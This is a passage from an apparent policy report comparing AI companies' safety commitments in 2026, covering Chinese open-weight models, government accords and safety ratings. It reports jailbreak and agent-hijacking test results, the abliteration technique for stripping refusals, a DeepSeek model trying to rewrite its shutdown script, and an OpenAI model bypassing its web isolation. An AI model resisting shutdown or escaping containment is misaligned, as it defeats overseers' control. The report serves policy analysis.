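A weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what other companies have released. If Moonshot released a more capable open model, a DeepSeek model that had needed the committee's approval might no longer need it. The L1 rule therefore works much like a competitor clause, a term in a safety framework that lets a developer relax a safeguard if a rival releases a comparable model without it. DeepSeek can reasonably argue that a second, weaker model adds little danger, but that argument relies on another company's decision that the first release was acceptable.

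DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it has not promised to publish its full analyses. Its ethics committee will include managers and product staff but does not have to include outside experts. Even so, DeepSeek has published much of what the Seoul commitments asked for without signing them, whereas none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December 2025.

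### Binding rules in China

Chinese developers also have legal duties, whichever voluntary commitments they sign. Since August 2023, national rules have governed generative AI services offered to the Chinese public, and many providers must complete a security assessment. These rules deal mainly with harms other than catastrophic misuse or loss of control. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that regulators were still concerned primarily with information security and political content, and much less with those two risks.

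Chinese courts are starting to address more autonomous systems. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which a provider of generative AI software is liable only if at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. That gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts usually consider fault after the harm has happened.

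Official guidance has gone further than the law. The nonbinding *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee TC260, warns that AI systems have begun to improve themselves and that their development might outpace human control. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that the government may set different rules for open models according to their risk. For now, the government has allowed companies to release very capable ones. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

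### Why open weights matter more than nationality

At least seven Chinese developers have highly capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American national security report. Anyone can download such a model, alter it and run it privately. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can fix a weak safeguard for every user or block someone who abuses the model, but no developer can do either for copies that people have downloaded.

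Training an open model to refuse dangerous requests helps only a little. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), points out that users can remove the refusal behaviour, for instance with a technique called abliteration. Safeguards at Anthropic or Google have no effect on someone using the altered copy.

The absence of DeepSeek or Moonshot may matter more than that of Amazon, because Amazon can still control access to the models it hosts, while developers of open models lose that control once they release them. American companies have released open models too, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, but they generally keep their best ones closed, and the strongest open models are now Chinese.

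Signing the commitments would not necessarily stop a developer from releasing a highly capable open-weight model. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments two years before it released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The Seoul text does not forbid open releases, and each signatory sets its own threshold for withholding a model.

### How the models perform in safety tests

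In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the testers used publicly known jailbreaks to request help with tasks such as phishing and writing malware. The DeepSeek models complied in 95 to 100% of tests and the American models in 5 to 12%. CAISI also found that attackers could far more easily trick the DeepSeek models into following hidden instructions when the models worked as agents.

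DeepSeek's next generation did no better in a separate test. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried to get DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help with terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every area. One public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged, including through DeepSeek's own online service, so the problem was not limited to open weights.

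GLM-5.2 had more mixed results in July 2026. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used jailbreaks, and none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. But it never refused in ten tasks where CAISI asked it to build a working attack on real software and didn't state a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

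These comparisons put the Chinese models at a disadvantage. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Zhipu might use, but tested the American models' safeguards with their developers' filters on. The results fairly represent what someone gets by downloading GLM-5.2, but they are a poor basis for comparing the companies' online services. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Zhipu's service might have produced different results.

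Later that month UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered Moonshot's newest model before the planned release of its weights. The safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting any of the attacks, so its abilities were the only limit:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable models in cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for building attacks on 41 browser flaws | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
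| Flaws for which it gained full ability to run its own code | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and deliberately included a route for the attacker, so the result shows a threat to small, poorly protected businesses more than to well-defended ones.

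There is less evidence on loss of control. ChinaTechNews reports that Concordia AI found a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without DeepSeek's filters and 12% with them. Laboratory tests do not show how often a model would resist shutdown in ordinary use, but the difference illustrates the protection people lose when they run the model themselves.

The companies publish few results from their own safety tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine models had results by launch. Many of the others were probably minor versions or models too weak to need much testing, and companies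 may have tested some in private. But GLM-5.2 was neither minor nor weak, and CAISI found no results from Zhipu on the model's cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

### How much protection the capability lag gives

The main reason to worry less is that Chinese models remain behind American ones. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar in overall ability to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier, and similar in cyber ability to an Anthropic model from four months earlier. Lawfare puts Kimi K3 about six months behind the American frontier. Governments and companies can use that time to see what a new capability does and, for hacking, to fix software before everyone has the same tool.

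Open models' lag behind closed ones only delays the harm. If closed models become dangerous and Chinese companies keep releasing their best models openly, an open model with the same abilities will probably follow within a year. Six months is not long enough to prepare hospitals for a new biological threat, though it may be enough to patch a browser.

The lag might also be shrinking. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scores near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. This is weak evidence until an independent group tests the model. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between two newer Claude models on coding, but GLM-5.2 scored well below an older Claude model in CAISI's private software test.

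### Whether the two systems are converging

Chinese companies may adopt similar safeguards without signing a Western document. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern. DeepSeek's policy is the best evidence for this. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also reports a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and new limits on Kimi's use for hacking, both after the July tests.

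Graylin and colleagues were more sceptical in August 2026, finding that Chinese developers generally treated safety as a matter of compliance and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. DeepSeek's policy has since made this look a little too pessimistic, at least about DeepSeek, but the policy is too new for anyone to know whether it will stop a release.

In January 2025, Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit, but only two did. Companies' own policies and Chinese regulation now seem more likely than signatures to bring the Chinese and Western systems together.

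### China as a reason for Western companies not to commit

Western companies also point to China when they discuss how much they can commit to. *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier development worldwide but said this would "require cooperation with China". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, replied that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

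Competition with China is a serious objection to a unilateral pause, because a company that stopped could lose its lead to a rival that didn't. It is a much weaker reason to refuse to test models or publish a safety framework, because these steps are far less burdensome and don't require a company to stop. It was also not among the main reasons Meta and xAI gave for their decisions on the Code of Practice.

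Several Chinese developers told Graylin that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because companies short of it are more likely to cut corners on testing. These developers have an obvious interest in getting more chips. Testing does require computing power, but a company needs almost none to write down what would make it withhold a model.

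## The White House accord and the Paris Call of 2026: different companies absent from each

Governments presented two AI safety texts in the autumn of 2026, the White House accord on 29 September and the Paris Call on 9 November. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord, and Microsoft and Mistral signed only the Paris Call. Amazon signed neither, nor did any Chinese developer. Because the texts came six weeks apart and addressed the same concerns, the split gives some idea of what companies look for when choosing which commitments to sign.

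### The accord's four layers

The accord followed a summer of testing incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which Mascellino connects with its wording on hacking. Anthropic alone had reported four. Some executives, most prominently Anthropic's Dario Amodei, wanted the whole industry to slow down. Trump hosted a lunch for the industry's leaders on 29 September and posted the accord late that day, with one page of text and one of signatures.

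The companies promised four "layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the wording, which comes to this:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developer wants) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways".
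2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

These layers closely resemble the four risk-management tasks in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had signed that chapter a year earlier, so the accord added little to their existing commitments. It added more for Meta and Nvidia, which had not signed the Code.

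A weakness of the third layer is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer plans to test only once, shortly before release, whether a model can help with chemical weapons, the auditor can confirm that the test took place and approve the system, even if a better test would have found a serious problem.

An audit of this kind could still have been useful that summer. Deutscher notes that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. An outside auditor who tried to get around that mechanism might have found the fault before the breach.

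Reporters disagreed about how firm the promises were. Deutscher wrote that the accord "urges" developers to adopt best practices, while the Indian news agency ANI wrote that it "mandates" them. The accord's closing sentence supports a reading closer to ANI's. In it, the companies wrote that they were "committed to doing this" whether or not a law required it, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which carried ANI's story. They also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve.

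The press uses two names for the document. ANI calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as does Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, an article for a privacy professionals' association. Mascellino, Deutscher and Stan, who all link to Trump's post, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Both names refer to the same text, which has six signatories, and the page may carry both.

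### A text drafted by one of its signatories

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the main author of the White House accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that the idea came out of a conversation he had at a White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. According to Stan, Zuckerberg sat beside Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and after they talked he discussed some principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Zuckerberg sent a draft round before the lunch, and Huang gathered support among the guests.

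Five people familiar with the meeting gave *Politico* much the same account, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment. The sources are all anonymous, but two news organisations agree on the main facts, and Zuckerberg explained the accord to reporters outside the White House.

An industry author has some advantages. Zuckerberg knows what a large developer can do, and his competitors could hardly complain that the rules came from someone who had never trained a model. He also worked fast, with about a week between the dinner and the signatures. He told reporters that the accord was "a start" and something "that the whole industry could come to".

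The aim of having every company accept the text also limits what it can contain, because the least willing company has a good deal of influence over it. The accord contains nothing about slowing down, for example, although this question had divided the industry in the weeks before. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*"

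Zuckerberg doesn't deserve all the blame for the omission, since Trump had vowed that same day not to "stifle" AI and was very unlikely to endorse a slowdown. But a different author might at least have included a deadline or a promise to publish the auditors' findings, neither of which would slow companies down much.

The fourth layer is also weaker at Meta than it sounds. Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so the directors on an "independent" committee would owe their seats to the person they oversee. The accord has no test of independence that would deal with this.

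Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch, but Microsoft and Amazon stayed out and do not appear to have given any public reason. The companies may have wanted more than a few days to study a text written by a competitor, or may have seen little value in another promise. They probably did not object to outside testing itself, since both had signed the EU Code, which normally calls for outside testers, and Microsoft accepted outside evaluation again in Paris.

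Their silence makes these absences harder to judge than Meta's refusal of the Code. Meta gave reasons, and critics could answer them.

### What "morally binding" is worth

Trump compared the accord to "a constitution", called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball notes that nobody announced any way to enforce it. Trump attributed this to frontier models being very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. He expected the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to catch anyone who used the models for harm.

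Those agencies pursue criminals and spies, and none of them is likely to check whether Meta has appointed an auditor. Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the one agency that has treated broken public promises as deception. The accord would give the commission a better case than the 2023 commitments did, because whether a company has a board committee for this work is a matter of fact. But the accord sets no deadline, so a company without a committee can say it is still setting one up.

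Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks to Americans. That is probably too strong, because the deadline in the voluntary Seoul commitments got several companies to publish safety frameworks. The White House accord, however, has no deadline.

The accord's defenders disagree on what it achieved. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, which Basu interpreted as treating the job as done. Amodei signed but, like Zuckerberg, stressed that it was only a start. He said ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion.

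If Zuckerberg and Amodei are right, the accord's value depends mostly on what follows it. Trump told reporters that the White House was considering a ten-person AI safety committee and that he would name an "AI czar" within days. The promised regular meetings could also produce firmer standards. But the accord does not set a date for the first meeting, and the companies did not promise to publish what they agree to at the meetings.

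### The Paris Call

President Macron of France hosted the second agreement at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. According to Stanciuc, the participants included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but neither the United States nor China signed. Macron wrote afterwards that "all" of the roughly fifty participants had made commitments, but far fewer signed.

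The Government of the Netherlands published the latest official list on 10 November. It names nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Prime Minister of Canada had published a list the day before that omitted Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which presumably joined late.

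The Canadian list also had the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society supporters, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. Oddly, Sakana AI is missing from the list on which Japan first appears. There is no public explanation, and a clerical error is as likely as a withdrawal.

The wording differs between versions too. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification, meaning checks on whether companies do what they claim, among the areas that need "tangible and immediate results". The Canadian text omits the word. None of the versions explains how verification would work.

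The Call has three parts. In the first, governments, researchers and developers agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and on loss of control. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them.

The second part deals with responsibility. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to building mechanisms to shut down a model's operations, "including during training and internal use". They acknowledge the danger of abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, but promise nothing specific about it. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

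In the third part, the signatories commit in general terms to sharing information about serious incidents. The details are much weaker, as the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. The governments do promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, one of the more concrete commitments in the document and one that doesn't depend on any company.

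### The two texts compared

| Subject | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls | Independent evaluators assess models, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | No promise | Mechanisms to shut down models within the developer's control |
| Publication | No promise; the auditors report to the board committee | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format, plus capabilities, limits and known risks |
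| Incident reporting | No promise beyond fixing problems internally | General commitment to share information |
| Internal oversight | A checking team and a board committee | "Working on" clear governance with independent oversight |
| Role of governments | None, though laws may follow | National authorities set or recognise safety standards and oversee compliance |
| Shared limit on risk | None | None |
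| Deadline or penalty | None | None |

The accord is firmer on outside testing. Every signatory must bring in an auditor, while signatories of the Call need only support outside evaluation when "appropriate". The Call's commitment also requires consistency with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that lets outsiders test very little could argue that it already complies.

Auditors under the accord examine a company's procedures, while evaluators under the Call examine the model itself. A company with excellent procedures could still release a model that helps with cyberattacks, and one with sloppy procedures could release a harmless model. Anyone who wanted real assurance would therefore ask for both checks, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed both texts.

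The Call is much stronger on shutdown. Its promise covers models that a company is still training or using only internally, and some of the summer's worst incidents happened during internal tests. Meta reported one of those incidents and did not sign. Its safety framework includes conditions for halting development and deployment, but deciding not to release a model is different from being able to stop one already running.

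The words "within their control" exclude downloaded copies of open-weight models, which Mistral and Black Forest Labs release and Hugging Face hosts.

The Call is clearly stronger than the accord on publication, because a company could fulfil the whole accord without telling the public anything, including who its auditor was or what its board committee decided. The four developers that signed only the accord had already promised at Seoul to publish some information. By staying out of the Call, they mainly avoid its standard format, which would let outsiders compare companies' results.

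CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc's report also points to its lack of shared risk limits. A shared limit would set the point at which a test result makes any company's model too dangerous to release. Without one, two developers could get the same alarming result on the same biology test and publish it in the same format, then one could release its model and the other hold back without either breaking its commitments.

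This is a serious gap, and the accord has it as well. The Seoul commitments at least made each company set its own limit. Comparable results would still help a little, because outsiders could see when one developer had released a model its rival would have withheld, and ask why. They can't do that when each company chooses its own tests and how to report them.

The accord and the Call probably differ most in the role they give governments. Signatories of the Call commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This adds little to the AI Act in the EU, but it would add more in a country where the government's standards were not legally binding. The United States did not sign the Call, so an American company that signed has accepted a principle its own government did not endorse.

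### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December, King Charles hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace for the launch of a third text, a set of ten principles on AI. Work on it had begun in September with a meeting at Dumfries House, the king's estate in Scotland. Huang and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions, then ran confidential talks on the wording.

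The principles set out aims. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to be shared fairly, and for humans to remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), adds "prudence at the frontier" but says the principles do not prescribe a regulatory system, and it mentions no promise about outside tests, shutdown or publication.

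It is unclear whether anyone signed the document. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) cites the BBC for a list of "signatories" that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the document has no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement supports Faisal, because it refers only to "participants" from those five companies, Amazon and "other major technology companies".

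The principles therefore have no holdouts in the strict sense. Nobody has named Meta, xAI or Mistral as a participant, but any of them could be among the "other" companies. Executives can help write principles without committing their companies to them. OpenAI came closest to a commitment in the announcement, where George Osborne, who runs its work with governments, welcomed the principles and wrote that safety should set "the pace of progress".

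### Why companies signed one text and not another

The simplest explanation is that companies prefer the text that demands less. Dumfries fits this explanation well. It demanded the least, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon all joined it after each had stayed out of at least one of the other two. The accord also attracted more frontier developers than the Call, and its signatories can keep everything they do private.

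Google fits this pattern less well because it signed the whole EU Code, which is far more demanding than the Paris Call and is overseen by a regulator. xAI signed the Code's longest and strictest chapter. The Call's overall burden therefore can't have deterred either company, although its standard format for publishing results may have. The AI Office keeps most of what signatories send it under the Code confidential, while the Call is meant to make comparable findings public.

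The host seems to have mattered more. Six of the eight American frontier developers signed in Washington and three in Paris, while France's only frontier developer signed in Paris. An American executive at a White House lunch is under some pressure to sign, with the president present and competitors ready to do so. Macron can't put the same pressure on Google or Nvidia, especially when the US government takes part in the discussion and then doesn't sign.

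Basu described Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters because of his calls to slow down, but Amodei still signed the White House accord. A company on bad terms with a government may have more reason to sign than one on good terms. Microsoft is the clear exception, an American company that declined the American text and accepted the French one. Neither the host nor the strength of the texts explains that choice.

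Helping to write a commitment probably makes a company almost certain to sign it, but does not seem to be necessary. Meta and Nvidia helped write the accord and signed it, while the other four signatories had no known part in drafting it. Meta refused to sign the EU Code, which independent experts wrote, but it did sign the Seoul commitments, which governments announced.

Meta's choices in 2026 fit all three explanations, because the accord was the less public text, had an American host and came from Meta's own chief executive. Only a different kind of offer could separate them, for example a stricter White House accord with published audits. Meta's answer would show whether it cares more about the host or the content. The Paris Call is an easier test, since it is still open and Google has already accepted harder obligations in Europe. If Google keeps refusing, it should at least explain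 which part of the Call it can't accept.

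## Do signatories behave differently from companies that stay out?

Anthropic and OpenAI signed all five regimes and have the best scores in the broadest independent safety rating. Among the other developers, signing is a poor predictor of ratings, and some signatories score worse than companies that signed nothing. The leaders were also ahead before the EU Code existed.

### Three ratings of AI companies

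The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3), and the institute averaged their grades.

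The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, so nobody can recalculate a score from the evidence. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. One indicator, whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, reflects its politics at least as much as its conduct.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The index measures openness, so a company could score well by candidly describing a dangerous model. It also depends on companies' cooperation. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted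 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers compiled the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral.

Stelling and colleagues rated only safety frameworks. In the 2026 revision of their study, no company scored above 34%, though a company that copied every best practice would score 51%. They checked whether a framework describes the right processes, but could not check whether those processes work. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. All twelve companies they rated had signed at Seoul, so the scores can only help compare signatories of the EU Code with companies outside it.

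The table shows the three ratings alongside the two regimes that best divide the twelve frontier developers. A dash means the rating does not cover the company.

| Developer | Seoul | EU Code | Safety Index, July 2026 (0 to 4.3) | Transparency Index, December 2025 | Framework score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 | Middle group | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 | Middle group | 33% |
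| Google | Yes | Yes | 2.01 | Middle group | 20% |
| Meta | Yes | No | 1.32 | Middle group | 21% |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | 0.88 | – | No framework |
| Alibaba | No | No | 0.87 | Middle group (26) | No framework |
| xAI | Yes | One chapter | 0.65 | Bottom group (14) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 | Middle group (32) | No framework |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | 0.33 | Bottom group | No framework |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | – | Middle group | 18% |
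| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | – | – | 18% |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | – | – | 16% |

### How strong the association is

In the Safety Index, the four companies that signed the whole Code average 1.82, and the four that signed none of it average 0.89. The gap is similar for the Seoul commitments, where the seven signatories average 1.45 and the two companies that did not sign, Alibaba and DeepSeek, average 0.67. But Zhipu and Mistral, the two Seoul signatories that had published no framework, average 0.61, which is no better than the companies that did not sign.

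Three regimes existed when the institute collected its evidence: the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the Code. If xAI's single chapter counts as a third of a signature, the number of signatures correlates strongly with the score across the nine companies, at about 0.78. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the correlation drops to about 0.17, which is negligible in a group of six. The association therefore comes almost entirely from these three companies, which sign nearly everything and score well.

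It is also partly circular, since signing the Code and signing at Seoul are two of the 37 indicators. This probably matters little, because no risk assessment indicator concerns signatures, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still lead that area with a C+ each, followed by Meta with a D+.

Answering the institute's survey predicts a company's rank better than signing the Code does. The five companies that answered are the top five, including Meta and Zhipu, which did not sign the Code. Their answers may have filled gaps in the public evidence, or open companies may be more willing to answer. Wan and colleagues likewise found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored much higher.

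The Code's signatories scored only slightly higher on transparency than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about areas such as usage policies. The type of customer a company sells to made a much bigger difference. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and average 78. The middle group averages 36 and contains four frontier developers that signed the Code and three that didn't.

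Signatories' safety frameworks score modestly higher than those of companies that stayed out. The five frontier developers that signed the whole Code and have a public framework average about 25%, against 18.5% for Meta and Nvidia. However, Meta, which refused the Code, scored higher than Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which signed it.

### Companies that do not fit the pattern

Mistral is the clearest case of a signatory with poor ratings. It signed at Seoul and accepted the whole Code, yet it came last in the Safety Index, whose reviewers criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down frontier risk. Mistral may have given the AI Office a good framework confidentially, but its models also did badly on public safety benchmarks, which do not depend on company documents.

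Alibaba signed none of the five regimes and got a C- for current harms, an area that covers benchmark results, serious incidents and military use. Three companies that each signed at least two regimes did worse, with Meta getting a D- and Mistral and xAI each getting an F. Alibaba's grade does not show that its models are safe, since several other Chinese models have failed much harsher tests.

Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and xAI publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives its model. xAI does so despite having declined the Code's Transparency chapter, while OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed all three chapters and publish none. Those three are not breaking the Code, which only asks signatories to give the prompt to the AI Office. xAI began publishing its prompts, probably mainly because of public embarrassment, after unauthorised changes to Grok's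 prompt in 2025 led the model to censor political content and later to make racially charged statements.

OpenAI's record on incident reporting is more troubling. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to report serious incidents to the authorities. But based on OpenAI's survey response, the Future of Life Institute reports that the company had no written requirement to notify any outside body. OpenAI may have been describing only its internal policies, not its obligations under the Code and the law. Even so, the answer is surprising because OpenAI had signed the chapter almost a year earlier.

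Holdouts sometimes do what signatories promised. DeepSeek had not signed at Seoul, but it published a risk policy after these ratings came out. Meta did not sign the Code, but in its latest framework it promises to publish a detailed description of how its models should behave, which is more than several signatories offer the public. Meta had not yet published that description when the institute collected its evidence, and Google and Mistral had no such document either.

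### Why a gap in scores does not show that signing works

A company that already tests its models and has published a framework gives up very little by signing a promise to do both, and it gets some good publicity. A company with no safety team would have to hire one, so it has more reason to refuse. Careful companies would then be more likely to sign, and signatories would score higher on safety even if signing changed nothing.

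The gap between signatories and holdouts is the effect of signing plus the gap that would have existed anyway. Ratings from a single date cannot separate the two.

For the leading companies, much of the gap existed before the Code appeared in July 2025. By August 2024, METR had described the detailed policies of three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the same three lead the Safety Index two years later. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first White House signatories also differed from other companies before they signed.

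Better evidence would come from tracking the same companies before and after they signed, and comparing any change with that of companies that did not sign over the same period. A deadline that applies only to signatories is especially useful because a company's general attitude to safety is unlikely to change in the week before it, so anything the company does differently that week is more likely to be due to the commitment.

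### What changed after companies signed

The Seoul deadline provides the best evidence of an effect. METR counted three frameworks six months before the deadline and twelve a month after it, all from signatories. Stelling and colleagues noted that when they revised their paper, Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. Companies that planned to write a framework may have been more willing to sign, but that does not explain why several published just before the deadline.

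The effect was on publication, and it did not guarantee much content, as the low framework scores show.

In July 2025, xAI signed one of the Code's three chapters and Meta refused to sign any, which allows a small test of whether signing changes behavior. That December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave xAI 1.17 and Meta 1.10. By July 2026, xAI had dropped to 0.65 and Meta had risen to 1.32, the opposite of what we would expect if signing improved conduct. The two sets of scores aren't fully comparable, because the institute had added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and xAI did not answer the survey this time. Still, there is little sign that the Code improved xAI's conduct relative to Meta's.

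xAI's framework also became weaker in one respect. The February 2025 draft had specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that xAI removed them from the final version in August, a few weeks after it agreed to sign the chapter on safety. Grok 4, released in between, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

The transparency scores for 2024 and 2025 fall on either side of the Code's publication:

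| Developer | Position on the Code | Change in transparency score |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Signed | -2 |
| Anthropic | Signed | -5 |
| Google | Signed | -6 |
| OpenAI | Signed | -14 |
| Mistral | Signed | -37 |
| Meta | Refused | -29 |

The five signatories lost an average of 13 points and Meta lost 29, but this is weak evidence that signing helped, because Meta is the only holdout in the comparison and Mistral, a signatory, lost more than Meta did. Wan and colleagues had also made several indicators harder, so some of the decline may reflect a stricter test. The Code is also unlikely to make companies more open with the public, because signatories send most of their documents to the AI Office.

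Signing did not prevent companies from retreating from their safety pledges. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all of which signed at Seoul, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model neared a danger threshold.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The best-studied parallel comes from the American chemical industry. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care in 1989, after disasters such as the gas leak at Bhopal had badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes called for reductions in pollution but didn't specify how much, and companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. By the time of the study, the association had never expelled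 a member for failing to meet the requirements.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic chemical releases that American law requires from factories. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They measured each facility's performance in three steps:

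1. They added up its emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones.
2. They estimated the emissions to expect from a facility of its size in the same line of business and the same year, using the formula *expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²*.
3. They subtracted expected from actual emissions. A positive result meant that the facility was dirtier than its peers.

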